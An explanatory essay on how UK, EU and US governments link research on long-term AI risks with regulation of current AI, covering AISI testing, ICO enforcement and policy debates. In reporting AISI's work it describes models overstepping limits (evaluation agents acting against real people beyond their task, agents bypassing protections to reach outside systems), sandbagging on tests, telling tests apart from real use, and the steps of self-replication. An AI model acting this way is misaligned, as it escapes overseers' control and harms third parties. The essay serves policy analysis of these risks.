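# How research on long-term AI risks is combined with regulation of present AI systems

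## What is being combined, and why?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body set up in 2023, tests advanced AI models for abilities that have not yet hurt anyone, such as copying themselves to new computers without being asked. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, deals with systems that people already use. According to its *Performance overview*, the ICO received 76,743 data protection complaints in 2025/26, up from 42,315 the year before, though these figures cover complaints on all subjects, not only AI. Governments in the UK, the European Union and the United States now do both kinds of work and connect them in different ways.

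AISI's testing is a form of anticipatory research, which studies hazards that have not yet occurred, or are only starting to appear, so that a response is ready in time. Regulators sometimes do this research too. In January 2026 the ICO published its early views on AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Inside Global Tech's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* (2026) places that work in the regulator's "Tech Futures" series, and Lewis Silkin (2026) describes the scenarios in it, one about agents that work badly and another about agents that work as designed but still threaten privacy.

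Such researchers worry most about long-horizon hazards, which are possible severe harms from AI whose timing, likelihood or mechanism is still uncertain. These hazards may turn out to be near in time, because "horizon" here refers to how far knowledge reaches. Examples include loss of control over AI systems and AI help with biological weapons. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

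Near-term regulation consists of binding rules and supervision for AI systems that people are building, using or selling now. In February 2026 the ICO (2026) opened formal investigations into the companies behind X and the chatbot Grok, after reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of real individuals, including children, without their consent. The ICO can fine a firm up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. SCL's *ICO announces investigation into Grok* (2026) records a new prohibition, introduced the same week, on creating or requesting such images. Another example is the UK's revised law on automated decision-making, which took effect at about the same time along with other data protection changes (Osborne Clarke, *Regulatory Outlook*).

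### Frontier models and how researchers test them

AISI works mostly on frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing text or computer code, and developers can adapt it to many products. Models that were at the frontier in 2023 no longer are. Legislators need a more fixed definition and usually choose a narrower one, often based on the amount of computing power used in training.

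An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. Some evaluations are sets of questions with graded answers. Others give the model a goal in a simulated environment, or compare people who have the model's help with people who don't. In one such comparison, in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts with access to frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

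The self-replication tests show how researchers can study an event that has never happened. A model that spread across the internet would have to obtain its own weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model), obtain computing power, install itself there and keep its access. AISI's test suite, RepliBench, breaks this sequence into separate, simplified tasks, such as passing a financial service's identity checks or buying computing time from a cloud provider. On 11 of the suite's 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did better on the early steps than on the later ones, and a real attempt would require completing every step in order without being noticed. AISI warns that success on RepliBench does not guarantee success outside it.

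Those scores measure what models can do, and there is less evidence about what they tend to do. AISI also studies sandbagging, in which a model strategically underperforms on a test, and it found that some models can do this when prompted to. It then searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests for models that reasoned openly about underperforming without being told to, and found none. AISI accepts that the search might have missed sandbagging that models didn't write about.

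Both abilities matter because they could contribute to loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. AISI considers the likelihood uncertain but says it monitors the risk because the worst case would be severe.

### Why "near-term" and "long-term" mislead

For some years, people who studied long-term AI risks and people who studied privacy or discrimination saw themselves as working in different fields. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) describes how the division arose. "Near-term" research addressed problems society already faced, such as algorithmic bias and accidents with self-driving cars. "Long-term" research began with superintelligence and later included other lasting consequences of very advanced AI, such as its effects on international security. The labels were soon applied to people as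 well as problems. In 2018 the researcher Seth Baum wrote of "presentists" and "futurists", and by then each side had critics in the other. Some called long-term worries a distraction, while others held that they mattered far more than everything else. Evidence bearing on this dispute over priorities has since emerged.

Prunkl and Whittlestone object that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" each combine several questions that have independent answers. A 2017 guide to AI policy defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by technology, as those that arise mainly once AI is much more advanced. A simple system already in use whose effects last for fifty years fits neither definition well. The labels also led people to argue about different questions. When the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings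 about superhuman AI, he cited a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on it arriving soon. The actual disagreement was about how important the problem is and whether anyone can usefully work on it today.

Prunkl and Whittlestone propose replacing the two labels with four dimensions, each a spectrum. The first is capabilities, or how advanced AI must be for the issue to arise. Self-replication lies towards the advanced end, because the best model of early 2023 failed at nearly all the steps, even in simplified form. The second is impacts, or how far into the future the effects reach. Their own example is injustice from present-day algorithms, which requires no advance in technology but could leave irreversible inequalities. The third is certainty, or how well understood the issue is. Non-consensual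 sexual imagery sits near the well-understood end, since Bengio and colleagues regard its occurrence as well documented, though systematic figures on its prevalence are scarce. The fourth is extremity, or the scale of the harm, and loss of control belongs at the extreme end.

Prunkl and Whittlestone's analysis is conceptual and not based on a survey of researchers. They concede that the dimensions overlap and that placing an issue on them takes judgement. The dimensions are still more useful to a government than the labels, because different dimensions matter for different decisions. Certainty matters most to a regulator, who has to state what a firm must do and then show that the firm has not done it. Extremity is the usual reason for paying researchers to study something no regulator could yet write a rule about. Prunkl and Whittlestone see a tension between certainty and extremity, since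 the most extreme possibilities tend to be the least certain, and they suspect that this tension drives much of the division between the camps.

The labels have also dated. Under the definitions used in 2020, a model that copies itself, does AI research or hides its abilities from testers would have counted as a long-term issue. AISI now has standing tests for all three, and had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the time of its trends report. Testing for a hazard does not prove that it has arrived, but the line between testing for a hazard and encountering it has become less clear. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, beyond the task it had set them. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute had given the agents internet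 access to mirror a real attacker's tools, and it paused its highest-risk cyber tests afterwards. Agents acting outside human direction satisfy the first half of the definition of loss of control. The episode probably did not come close to satisfying the second half, though one of AISI's remedies was to start monitoring evaluations in real time.

Prunkl later became one of the two lead writers of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which selects risks by the capabilities involved rather than by when they occur. It covers "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and some of which already cause documented harm. This scope is clearer but narrower than that of the 2025 edition, which also covered bias, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition leaves those topics to other assessments.

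### The Collingridge dilemma

Governments have reason to connect research with regulation because they usually can't wait until a hazard is well understood before they legislate. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, described the dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in the life of a technology, changing its course is easy, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say which change is needed. By the time the effects are plain, industries and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

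Shen (2026) argues that AI sharpens the dilemma because it develops quickly, is opaque, spreads across sectors and can fail in ways that cascade. Opacity plausibly prolongs the shortage of information, while speed and spread bring on the shortage of power. However, Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* describes states as warier of regulating too much than too little, except for the EU and, at times, China.

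One response is to focus on a period when both shortages are tolerable. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* proposes studying the applications and impacts that current research could lead to in the next 5 to 15 years. These are near enough to ground in evidence and far enough off that nothing is entrenched yet. The reasoning is sound, but the window now looks too distant, at least for frontier models, whose scores on AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in about two and a half years.

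Simple arithmetic shows why research and rules need each other here. Let T be the time until a hazard can do serious harm, R the time until researchers understand it well enough to say what a rule should require, and L the time the government then takes to make the rule and bring firms into line. The rule arrives in time only if

R + L < T.

Anticipatory research shortens R, and a regulator that already has staff, legal powers and contacts inside the firms shortens L. A government that funds only research may see a hazard coming but be unable to act on it. If it has only regulators, it will tend to learn of the hazard after people have been harmed.

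Neither L nor T is easy to measure, but some figures can be compared. Stan (2026) reports in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* that the ICO needed two years of scrutiny to get ten large AI developers to change, or promise to change, how they handle personal data. Using outside data, AISI estimated that open-source models match the best closed models after four to eight months. That lag matters because anyone can download an open model and strip out its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The comparison is loose because data protection practices differ from dangerous capabilities, and the lag comes from general benchmarks. Even so, it suggests that a capability could spread from a few companies to everyone faster than a regulator ordinarily gets companies to change their conduct.

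The inequality leaves out the harm a bad rule can do. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work. The precautionary principle addresses how far to act before R is over. It holds that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm.

### Four ways to link research and rules

The loosest arrangement is to have separate bodies work in parallel, each with its own remit. AISI and the ICO work this way, though their work sometimes overlaps. In October 2026 the ICO disclosed that it had been asking about recent tests and deployments of AI agents, after reports that some agents had bypassed protections and reached outside systems. According to Stan, it questioned AISI, the state's own research institute, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Parallel bodies can stay independent of each other, but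 one may have no duty to use what the other finds.

A research body can also advise the people who write or enforce the rules. AISI has partly taken on this role without making rules itself. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it offers to help establish good practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", and says it does not want to impose requirements on developers. The government's announcement of the trends report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, similarly presents the findings as data for decision makers, not as policy recommendations. An institute without legal powers is limited in what it can do, because someone else has to turn its evidence into a duty.

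The same body can also do both the research and the regulation. The ICO does this on a small scale. It wrote scenarios about AI agents in January 2026, and it can investigate and fine firms that build agents. By October it had opened a six-week call for evidence on them. But writing scenarios is very different from testing models in a laboratory, and the more important case is the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act.

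The fourth link is that legislators can write rules that change when new findings arrive. Demos Helsinki's *What is the Collingridge dilemma* recommends "experimental governance", in which the parties affected by a technology collaborate from an early stage onward. The ICO's regulatory sandbox is a modest step of this kind, and Lewis Silkin says the ICO will keep inviting innovators to it. Participants in the discussions behind ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) wanted worldwide horizon-scanning and shared early-warning systems to inform governance that can adapt.

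A more exact version is the if-then commitment, which requires given safeguards to be in place if a model shows a given capability. The level that triggers this duty is called a risk threshold. In terms of the inequality, most of L is spent in advance, because the legislature has already settled what should follow and only the test result is missing. Developers adopted the idea first, in written policies called frontier safety frameworks, which state which dangerous capabilities they test for and how they will respond. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that most such measures are still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of them into law. An if-then rule depends heavily on its test, and they warn that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected and the duty would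 never be triggered.

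## Does attention to long-term risk crowd out present harms?

Some critics argue that research on long-term AI risks takes money, skilled staff and legislators' time away from people whom AI is already harming. In 2016, for example, the researcher Kate Crawford wrote in the *New York Times* that worry about machines smarter than humans distracted from discrimination by software already in use. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, treats that passage as typical of the dispute.

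### The distraction charge

The best-known version of this argument dates from March 2023, after the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published on the website of the DAIR Institute, Gebru's research organisation. They objected that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, such as the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs and holding them accountable for their products' outputs. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, including migrants who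 face "digital border walls" and workers traumatised by filtering chatbot output.

Gebru and colleagues' argument concerns responsibility as well as attention. They argue that talk of "powerful digital minds" makes the machine look like the one who acts, so people overlook the company that built it. Evidence that people can worry about two things at once would not refute this second argument.

Other critics added that the warnings benefit AI companies. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were among more than 350 people who signed a one-sentence statement ranking extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). *Nature*'s editors then wrote that the image of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry", a line that Price (2024) quotes and disputes in *Big bang, low bar*. Margaret Mitchell,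 one of Gebru's co-authors, similarly argued in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the pause letter's priorities benefit FLI's supporters.

Self-interest is a good reason to check a warning, but it doesn't make the warning false. Some critics have interests too. Butterick (2026), a lawyer for the plaintiffs in eight lawsuits over AI training, complains in *Big AI to humanity* that science-fiction scenarios express fear without pointing to any realistic change in policy. He does accept one part of those scenarios, saying that AI systems are already hacking their way out of their containers.

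CEPS's *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024) is a more theoretical version of the charge. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, aims it at longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be the top priority today. Governments normally discount later costs and benefits, so that a harm H arriving in t years counts as

H / (1 + r)^t,

where r is the yearly discount rate. At 3%, a harm a century away counts for about a nineteenth of the same harm today. CEPS argues that longtermists in effect set r to zero. Since future people could far outnumber the living, preventing extinction then outweighs everything else a government might do. CEPS adds that longtermists overlook climate change and pandemics, which AI might help to reduce, and that they have no way of weighing survival against education, work or health.

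This objection is strongest against people who expect the danger in the distant future, and many no longer do. Häggström (2024) notes in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that estimates of the time until a critical breakthrough had shrunk from decades to, in many cases, less than ten years. At a 3% annual discount rate, a harm ten years away keeps about three quarters of its weight, so anyone who expects it by then doesn't need an unusually low rate to care about it. The remaining dispute is over how likely the harm is.

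The UK House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from cyber attacks, child abuse material and disinformation, but accepted that nobody could rule catastrophe out. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither fear of extinction nor the usual list of immediate harms captures what AI could do in the global South, and that wealthy countries' fears about the future attract investment at the expense of people who are suffering now.

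### The mirror charge

The opposite complaint is that governments that regulate only the harms they can see will be unprepared for larger ones. The philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly made this complaint in a 2023 letter to *Nature*, *AI governance must deal with long-term risks as well*, and argued it at length in *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023). They start from a rule of risk management that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. In arithmetic terms, a precaution that costs c and would prevent a harm H is worth taking when the probability of the harm exceeds c/H, a threshold that falls as H grows.

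Hospitals and courts already decide how much evidence they need by weighing the harm a mistake would do. Emergency rooms test many healthy people with chest pain so as to miss few heart attacks, while criminal courts acquit some guilty people to avoid convicting innocent ones. Price and Connelly cite the space shuttle *Challenger* as a warning. It exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned against launching in the cold. NASA's managers aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, but its engineers put the risk nearer one in 100. For AI that might threaten everyone, Price and Connelly suggest the accident rate of commercial flights, about one in 10 million, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

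But if H is large enough, the rule seems to justify any precaution against any story, however absurd. Price replies that governments have to rely on expert judgement, and that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% probability to outcomes such as human extinction. The rule gives a government a reason to keep a risk on its list, but it doesn't determine how many inspectors to move from one risk to another, and Price accepts that finite time and money force choices. It also gives no reason to neglect bias or surveillance, whose probability is already close to one.

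Few people argue for neglecting present harms. Häggström, whose sympathies lie with safety research, found that calls for the other camp to be quiet came overwhelmingly from the ethics side, though he had expected them from both. He also found that safety researchers rarely objected to the ethicists' actual work. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* (2026) makes a newer, political version of the opposite charge, arguing that the left has ceded the debate about advanced AI to the right by refusing to take the technology seriously.

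### What the survey experiments found

In 2024, Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments to test whether warnings of catastrophe make the public less concerned about present harms. The experiments included 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. One group read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, another read five about immediate risks, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines.

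Participants then rated AI's capability to cause each kind of harm (Studies 1 and 3), and how likely the harm was within ten years and how significant its impact would be (Studies 2 and 3). The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. If the distraction hypothesis were correct, the same headlines would lower ratings of immediate harms.

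| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential-risk headlines | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
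| Impact if they occur | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occur | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P-value is the probability of an effect at least as large as the one observed if the headlines made no difference. The adjustment accounts for the number of hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 in advance across the three studies. Six of the seven estimates are increases, though only one is clearly distinguishable from chance. The seventh is a fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harms, with a P-value just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

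Study 3, which was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one per category, did not reproduce that fall. Its unadjusted P-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so a true fall of more than about 0.2 points in that population is unlikely. However, half of the people in Study 2 were British and everyone in Study 3 was American, so the evidence is less conclusive for Britain.

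In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. The experiments support this for ordinary readers, who in any case rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, but they can't show what happens to budgets or laws. Each participant saw a handful of headlines once and could rate both kinds of risk highly, whereas a minister with room for one bill has to choose. The first two studies also asked participants to rank the risks, which does force a choice, but Hoes and Gilardi used the separate ratings for their published test of whether long-term risks distract from present ones.

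Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that concern rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, any significant distraction from present harms would have to happen among funders, officials and legislators rather than the public.

### Money and legislative time

There is little direct evidence on whether attention to long-term risk crowds out present harms. Häggström sets out what such evidence would have to settle. Let A be the attention and money going to catastrophic risks, B the amount going to present harms, and C the total. If C is fixed, every gain for A is a loss for B. But interest in A might also draw newcomers to the whole subject, which would increase C. If C grows by k units for each unit added to A, B changes by k − 1 units, so present harms get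 more attention and money whenever k is greater than 1.

Häggström summarises two early attempts to test whether attention to long-term risk reduces or increases support for work on present harms. In an experiment, Friedrich found that people who had first been exposed to AI safety concerns were more supportive of addressing problems in AI ethics. Grunewald examined several proxies for attention and resources after the open letters of spring 2023, and found that AI ethics gained substantially over the rest of that year. The Ford Foundation's grants to the DAIR Institute fit this pattern, rising from $1 million over three years in 2021 to $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. But ChatGPT had made everything to do with AI more prominent, and nobody knows what AI ethics groups would have received that year without the warnings of extinction.

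Governments' agendas are mixed evidence. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the safety of advanced models. CEPS itself concluded that alarm had not swayed the EU's legislators, since the AI Act kept its focus on systems in everyday use even after the Commission's president spoke of extinction in her 2023 State of the Union address. But three of the four discussions of risk at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 dealt with subjects close to catastrophe, and only one with democracy, rights and fairness. The narrower scope of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* also suggests that present harms are getting less attention, though leaving bias and privacy to other assessments is reasonable if governments read those as closely.

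None of this measures the resources that might be crowded out, such as a regulator's enforcement budget or a committee's hours. A convincing test would compare those resources before and after 2023, in countries where warnings of catastrophe had more influence and in countries where they had less.

Work on long-term risks is less likely to divert effort from present harms when separate institutions handle them. Just Security's *Weighing the Risks* argues that different people are responsible for different risks. Governments can address bias and privacy through existing regulations and standards, while control over powerful systems depends more on research and on how companies build their models. In the UK, AISI's testers would not otherwise have been handling complaints made to the ICO. But the two bodies still draw on the same public funds and compete for some of the same people. Baum noted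 in 2018 that private salaries already made it hard for government to hire AI experts.

### Proposals for working together

Several writers have proposed ways to resolve the dispute or work around it. The proposal in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) requires the least agreement, because each camp need only accept that the other's work is useful to its own. Policies and collaborations formed now could shape long-term outcomes, so long-termists should care about them, and people working on privacy or bias could use the long-termists' forecasting and contingency planning. A duty to report AI incidents serves both camps, since the same database can record a biased hiring tool and an agent that escaped its test environment. However, the proposal does not help a funder with only one grant to give, because two projects can be useful to each other and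 still compete for money.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, propose that people agree on policies even when they disagree about the reasons for them. They borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorised agreement" from constitutional law, where it suits urgent matters on which disputes can't be resolved soon. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as one precedent. They suggest four areas for AI: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, limits on military AI, protection of public debate from disinformation, and protection of citizens from systems that covertly shape their behaviour. People worried about surveillance today and people worried that a future regime could permanently lock in its values can both support the last of these.

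Stix and Maas use historical cases to argue that researchers benefit from unity. Scientists who opposed anti-missile systems maintained a high level of consensus on concrete goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting them, whereas a public feud among nanotechnologists in 2003 reduced their field to a caricature. These are selected cases, and Stix and Maas acknowledge weaknesses in the kind of agreement they propose. It may break suddenly when circumstances change, because nobody has examined its limits. As a stopgap, it may also cut short a discussion that would have produced a better policy. And an agreement only that developers should be "responsible" gives regulators nothing they can enforce.

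Efforts to address present harms and long-term risks are likely to conflict over openness. Gebru and colleagues want companies to disclose model designs, while people worried about catastrophic misuse may want some of the same details kept secret, a disagreement that more money would not resolve.

In *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) call for agreement on a set of controls covering the design, training, release and later modification of a model. Their main example is red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The same exercise can reveal toxic outputs, how easily users can manipulate the model, and how much dangerous information it contains. They also argue that fear of catastrophe may win votes for a law from people who would not have been persuaded by concerns about discrimination or privacy.

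The argument is persuasive about the legal power to demand tests, and less so about carrying them out. Testing for discrimination in hiring and testing for help with biological weapons take different specialists, and an agency with ten posts has to divide them between the two. Liability for damage, another shared control, deters the largest harms least, because a company can't pay for a harm larger than everything it owns.

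Baum proposes replacing the split between present and future with one between "intellectualists", who build AI for its scientific interest, and "societalists", who build it for its effects on society. Societalists would only have to agree that those effects matter, and could still disagree about which matter most. More AI experts in permanent government posts would help all of them, because staff who learn on today's systems will still be there when harder problems arise. But those staff have limited time, and Baum's realignment doesn't determine how they should spend it. He also mentions broadly worded rules, such as one to choose the design "more beneficial to society", which would still apply as the technology changes. But a regulator would struggle to prove that a firm had broken such a rule.

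Sætra and Danaher, whom Price cites in support of a joined-up approach, make the most demanding proposal. They want both camps to place their concerns on an ordinary risk matrix, which rates each risk by likelihood and impact. Managers who use such a matrix then tolerate a risk, treat it, transfer it or end the activity that causes it. A chemical company does this when it cleans up spills while planning for the end of its carbon-intensive business. An audit of AI in a water system fits the method well, because it can look for both unfair treatment of customers and a gradual loss of human control. The method is harder to apply when money is short, because dividing a budget by expected harm requires probabilities, and the camps disagree about the probability of catastrophe. Sætra and Danaher also expect some critics to reject the method because they see the choice of which risks to measure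 as already political.

All five proposals work better for rules that place costs on companies than for governments' own spending. A legislature can require developers to test for both discrimination and dangerous capabilities at little public expense. But public staff have to check the results, and the two aims compete for their time.

### The "missing quadrant"

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) draws the dividing line elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor had already moved away from the present-harms side. Their newsletter, *AI Snake Oil*, covered AI's current and near-term effects. In 2025 they renamed it after *AI as Normal Technology*, their April essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which compared AI to electricity and the internet and rejected the picture of it as a separate, superintelligent species. *A guide to understanding AI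 as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) announced that they would turn to the medium-term future.

A chart in the 2026 essay plots how seriously people take AI's power to transform society against how seriously they take regulation, professional habits, organisational inertia and other bottlenecks that slow its effects. Kapoor and colleagues place many AI executives in the corner for people who take only the technology seriously, along with some of the industry's strongest critics, who see slowing AI's progress as the main way to stay safe. People in the opposite corner treat present institutions as fixed and want AI to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues describe the quadrant for people who take both the technology and the bottlenecks seriously as sparsely occupied.

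Kapoor and colleagues use the example of medicine, where enthusiasts claim that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases and sceptics answer that clinical trials take years however fast AI finds drugs. They think the sceptics are right about the bottleneck but should also ask whether regulators could make trials faster and more efficient.

They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, aligning models with human aims and limiting who can obtain them cannot be enough. They want resilience, which they call the most neglected component today, to become central. A hospital benefits from being able to keep treating patients during a cyber attack, whether a criminal or an AI agent launched it, so spending on resilience can help address both present harms and long-term risks without requiring people to agree on how likely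 catastrophe is. They still want early warnings, so they plan to test regularly whether AI can do open-ended AI research. In the first test, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents had written.

The essay announces a new research organisation, STABL, so it offers an agenda more than results. One difficulty is that if the speed of human and organisational change limits how fast AI transforms society, it also limits how fast governments can carry out the reforms that Kapoor and colleagues want. Some hazards are not limited in this way, since a person who downloads a dangerous model can misuse it without waiting for any institution to change.

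## Should governments regulate before the evidence is in?

A government that takes both present harms and long-term risks seriously still has to decide how much evidence it needs before it regulates. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems become more capable from month to month, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Rules based on thin evidence may achieve nothing or do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to preventable damage.

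Collingridge saw a similar dilemma in technology generally, but Bengio and colleagues describe ten features of AI that make it worse, some of which concern testing. In one experiment, language models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. They scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models, so a regulator who looked only at the scores would have missed the problem.

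AI developers have evidence that outsiders lack, including which data they used, which safety problems came up in training and how their unreleased models perform. Outsiders can't repeat the work because the cost of training a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. The harm often falls on people who are neither the developers nor their customers, so developers have less reason to investigate it.

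Waiting may not end the shortage of evidence. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) thinks a mature science of AI risk could take decades, and that firm answers to some questions may come only after dangerous systems exist. He wants companies to publish rough safety policies early and revise them often, as they do with their products. He concedes that governments can't easily do the same, because every change to a law starts a new political battle. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and discloses a financial interest in two AI companies, but his point about legislation doesn't depend on trusting either company.

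### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the most expensive AI models. Members of Congress had told him there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties, and Newsom also asked for rules based on science. The same year, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and sixteen co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies to address them.

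*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that requiring evidence before regulating can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023, after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, Microsoft corrected the chatbot but never published an account of what had gone wrong. Companies also have reasons not to write dangers down. The paper quotes a legal guide which warns that an engineer's email about a design flaw may later help the other side in court. Harms that are hard to measure get less study, and a kind of failure that has never happened leaves no record. The space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, flew nine times without disaster before the launch that destroyed it.

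Casper and colleagues also draw attention to who does the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the twenty organisations with the most papers at the 2023 NeurIPS conference, one of the largest in machine learning. Five of the seventeen people who wrote *A Path* had company ties that the article did not disclose, though a later note said that some had unlisted affiliations.

Casper and colleagues compare recent statements about AI with older ones about tobacco and the climate. In 1965 a cancer doctor urged the US Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 Fred Singer argued that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic measures. These parallels are a reason to question the motives behind calls for more evidence, but they can't establish the motive in any particular case, since an honest critic of a badly designed rule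 would also ask for evidence.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how developers go about their work. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding of a risk can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because a duty to register large models or report serious incidents is most valuable to a government that knows little. They list fifteen measures that would produce evidence. By their count, the EU had nine fully in place in February 2025, and the UK had one, its research institute.

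They probably understate how burdensome process rules can be. A company wrongly covered by a registration rule fills in some unnecessary forms. But if a government requires an independent risk assessment before every release, and few people are qualified to do one, the wait for an assessor could delay products as effectively as a ban.

By mid-2025 Bommasani's group, which had grown to twenty, agreed with much of this. They too now cited tobacco and fossil fuels as cases in which people had used talk of evidence to justify inaction, and they listed their ties to companies. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require developers to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release and protect outside researchers who probe models in good faith. Casper and colleagues' list covers all four subjects.

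The remaining dispute is mostly over the standard for substantive rules. Bommasani's group wants researchers to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. This sensibly avoids blaming AI for what people could already do. But as Casper and colleagues point out, any estimate of marginal risk for a hazard that has not yet occurred is partly a forecast, and a legislature that insisted on measurements would have to wait for the harm. The two groups also differ over rules that apply above a set amount of training compute. Bommasani's group warns against relying on such a crude measure alone, while Casper and colleagues defend it for process rules, where including a harmless model adds little burden.

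California has since passed another bill, SB 53, in an area where the two groups agree. It requires frontier developers to publish their policies on catastrophic risk. But a government can't rely on a published policy to decide when to stop a release. It also needs some principle for acting under uncertainty.

### How much caution does precaution require?

The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for regulating before the evidence is in, and it has a weak form and a strong form. Under the weak form, which appears in the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, governments may not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for postponing "cost-effective measures", but how much they should do is left open. The strong form reverses the burden of proof, so anyone who wants to do something that might endanger health or safety must first show that it is safe. A licensing system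 that admitted only AI models already proven safe would come close to the strong form.

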